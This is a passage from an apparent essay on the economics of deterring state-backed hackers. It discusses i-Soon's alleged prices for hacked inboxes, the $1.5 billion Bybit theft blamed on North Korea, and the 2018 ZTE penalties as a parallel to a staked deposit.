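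Contractors can also be expensive. US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that i-Soon, a Chinese company, had charged government agencies $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. At the lower price, an OC4 budget of $10 million would pay for 1,000 inboxes. The gap between these prices and Baratov's $100 may reflect harder targets, better intelligence or a government customer willing to pay more. Agencies that hire contractors also depend on the contractors' security, and in 2024 somebody leaked a large set of i-Soon's internal documents.

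Some states attack for money. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At face value, that would cover two to four years of North Korea's alleged spending on cyber operations. Economic defences designed for thieves should deter such a state up to a point, because they make attacks less profitable. The threat of prison is a much weaker deterrent, since hackers who stay in North Korea face almost no risk of arrest for stealing on its behalf.

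State-owned firms can be more vulnerable to punishment than the governments behind them. In 2018, the United States barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks. To resume, it paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. The escrow is much like a validator's stake, except that a government decides when to confiscate it. These penalties would not work against an intelligence agency, which has no American suppliers to lose and would never put up the escrow.
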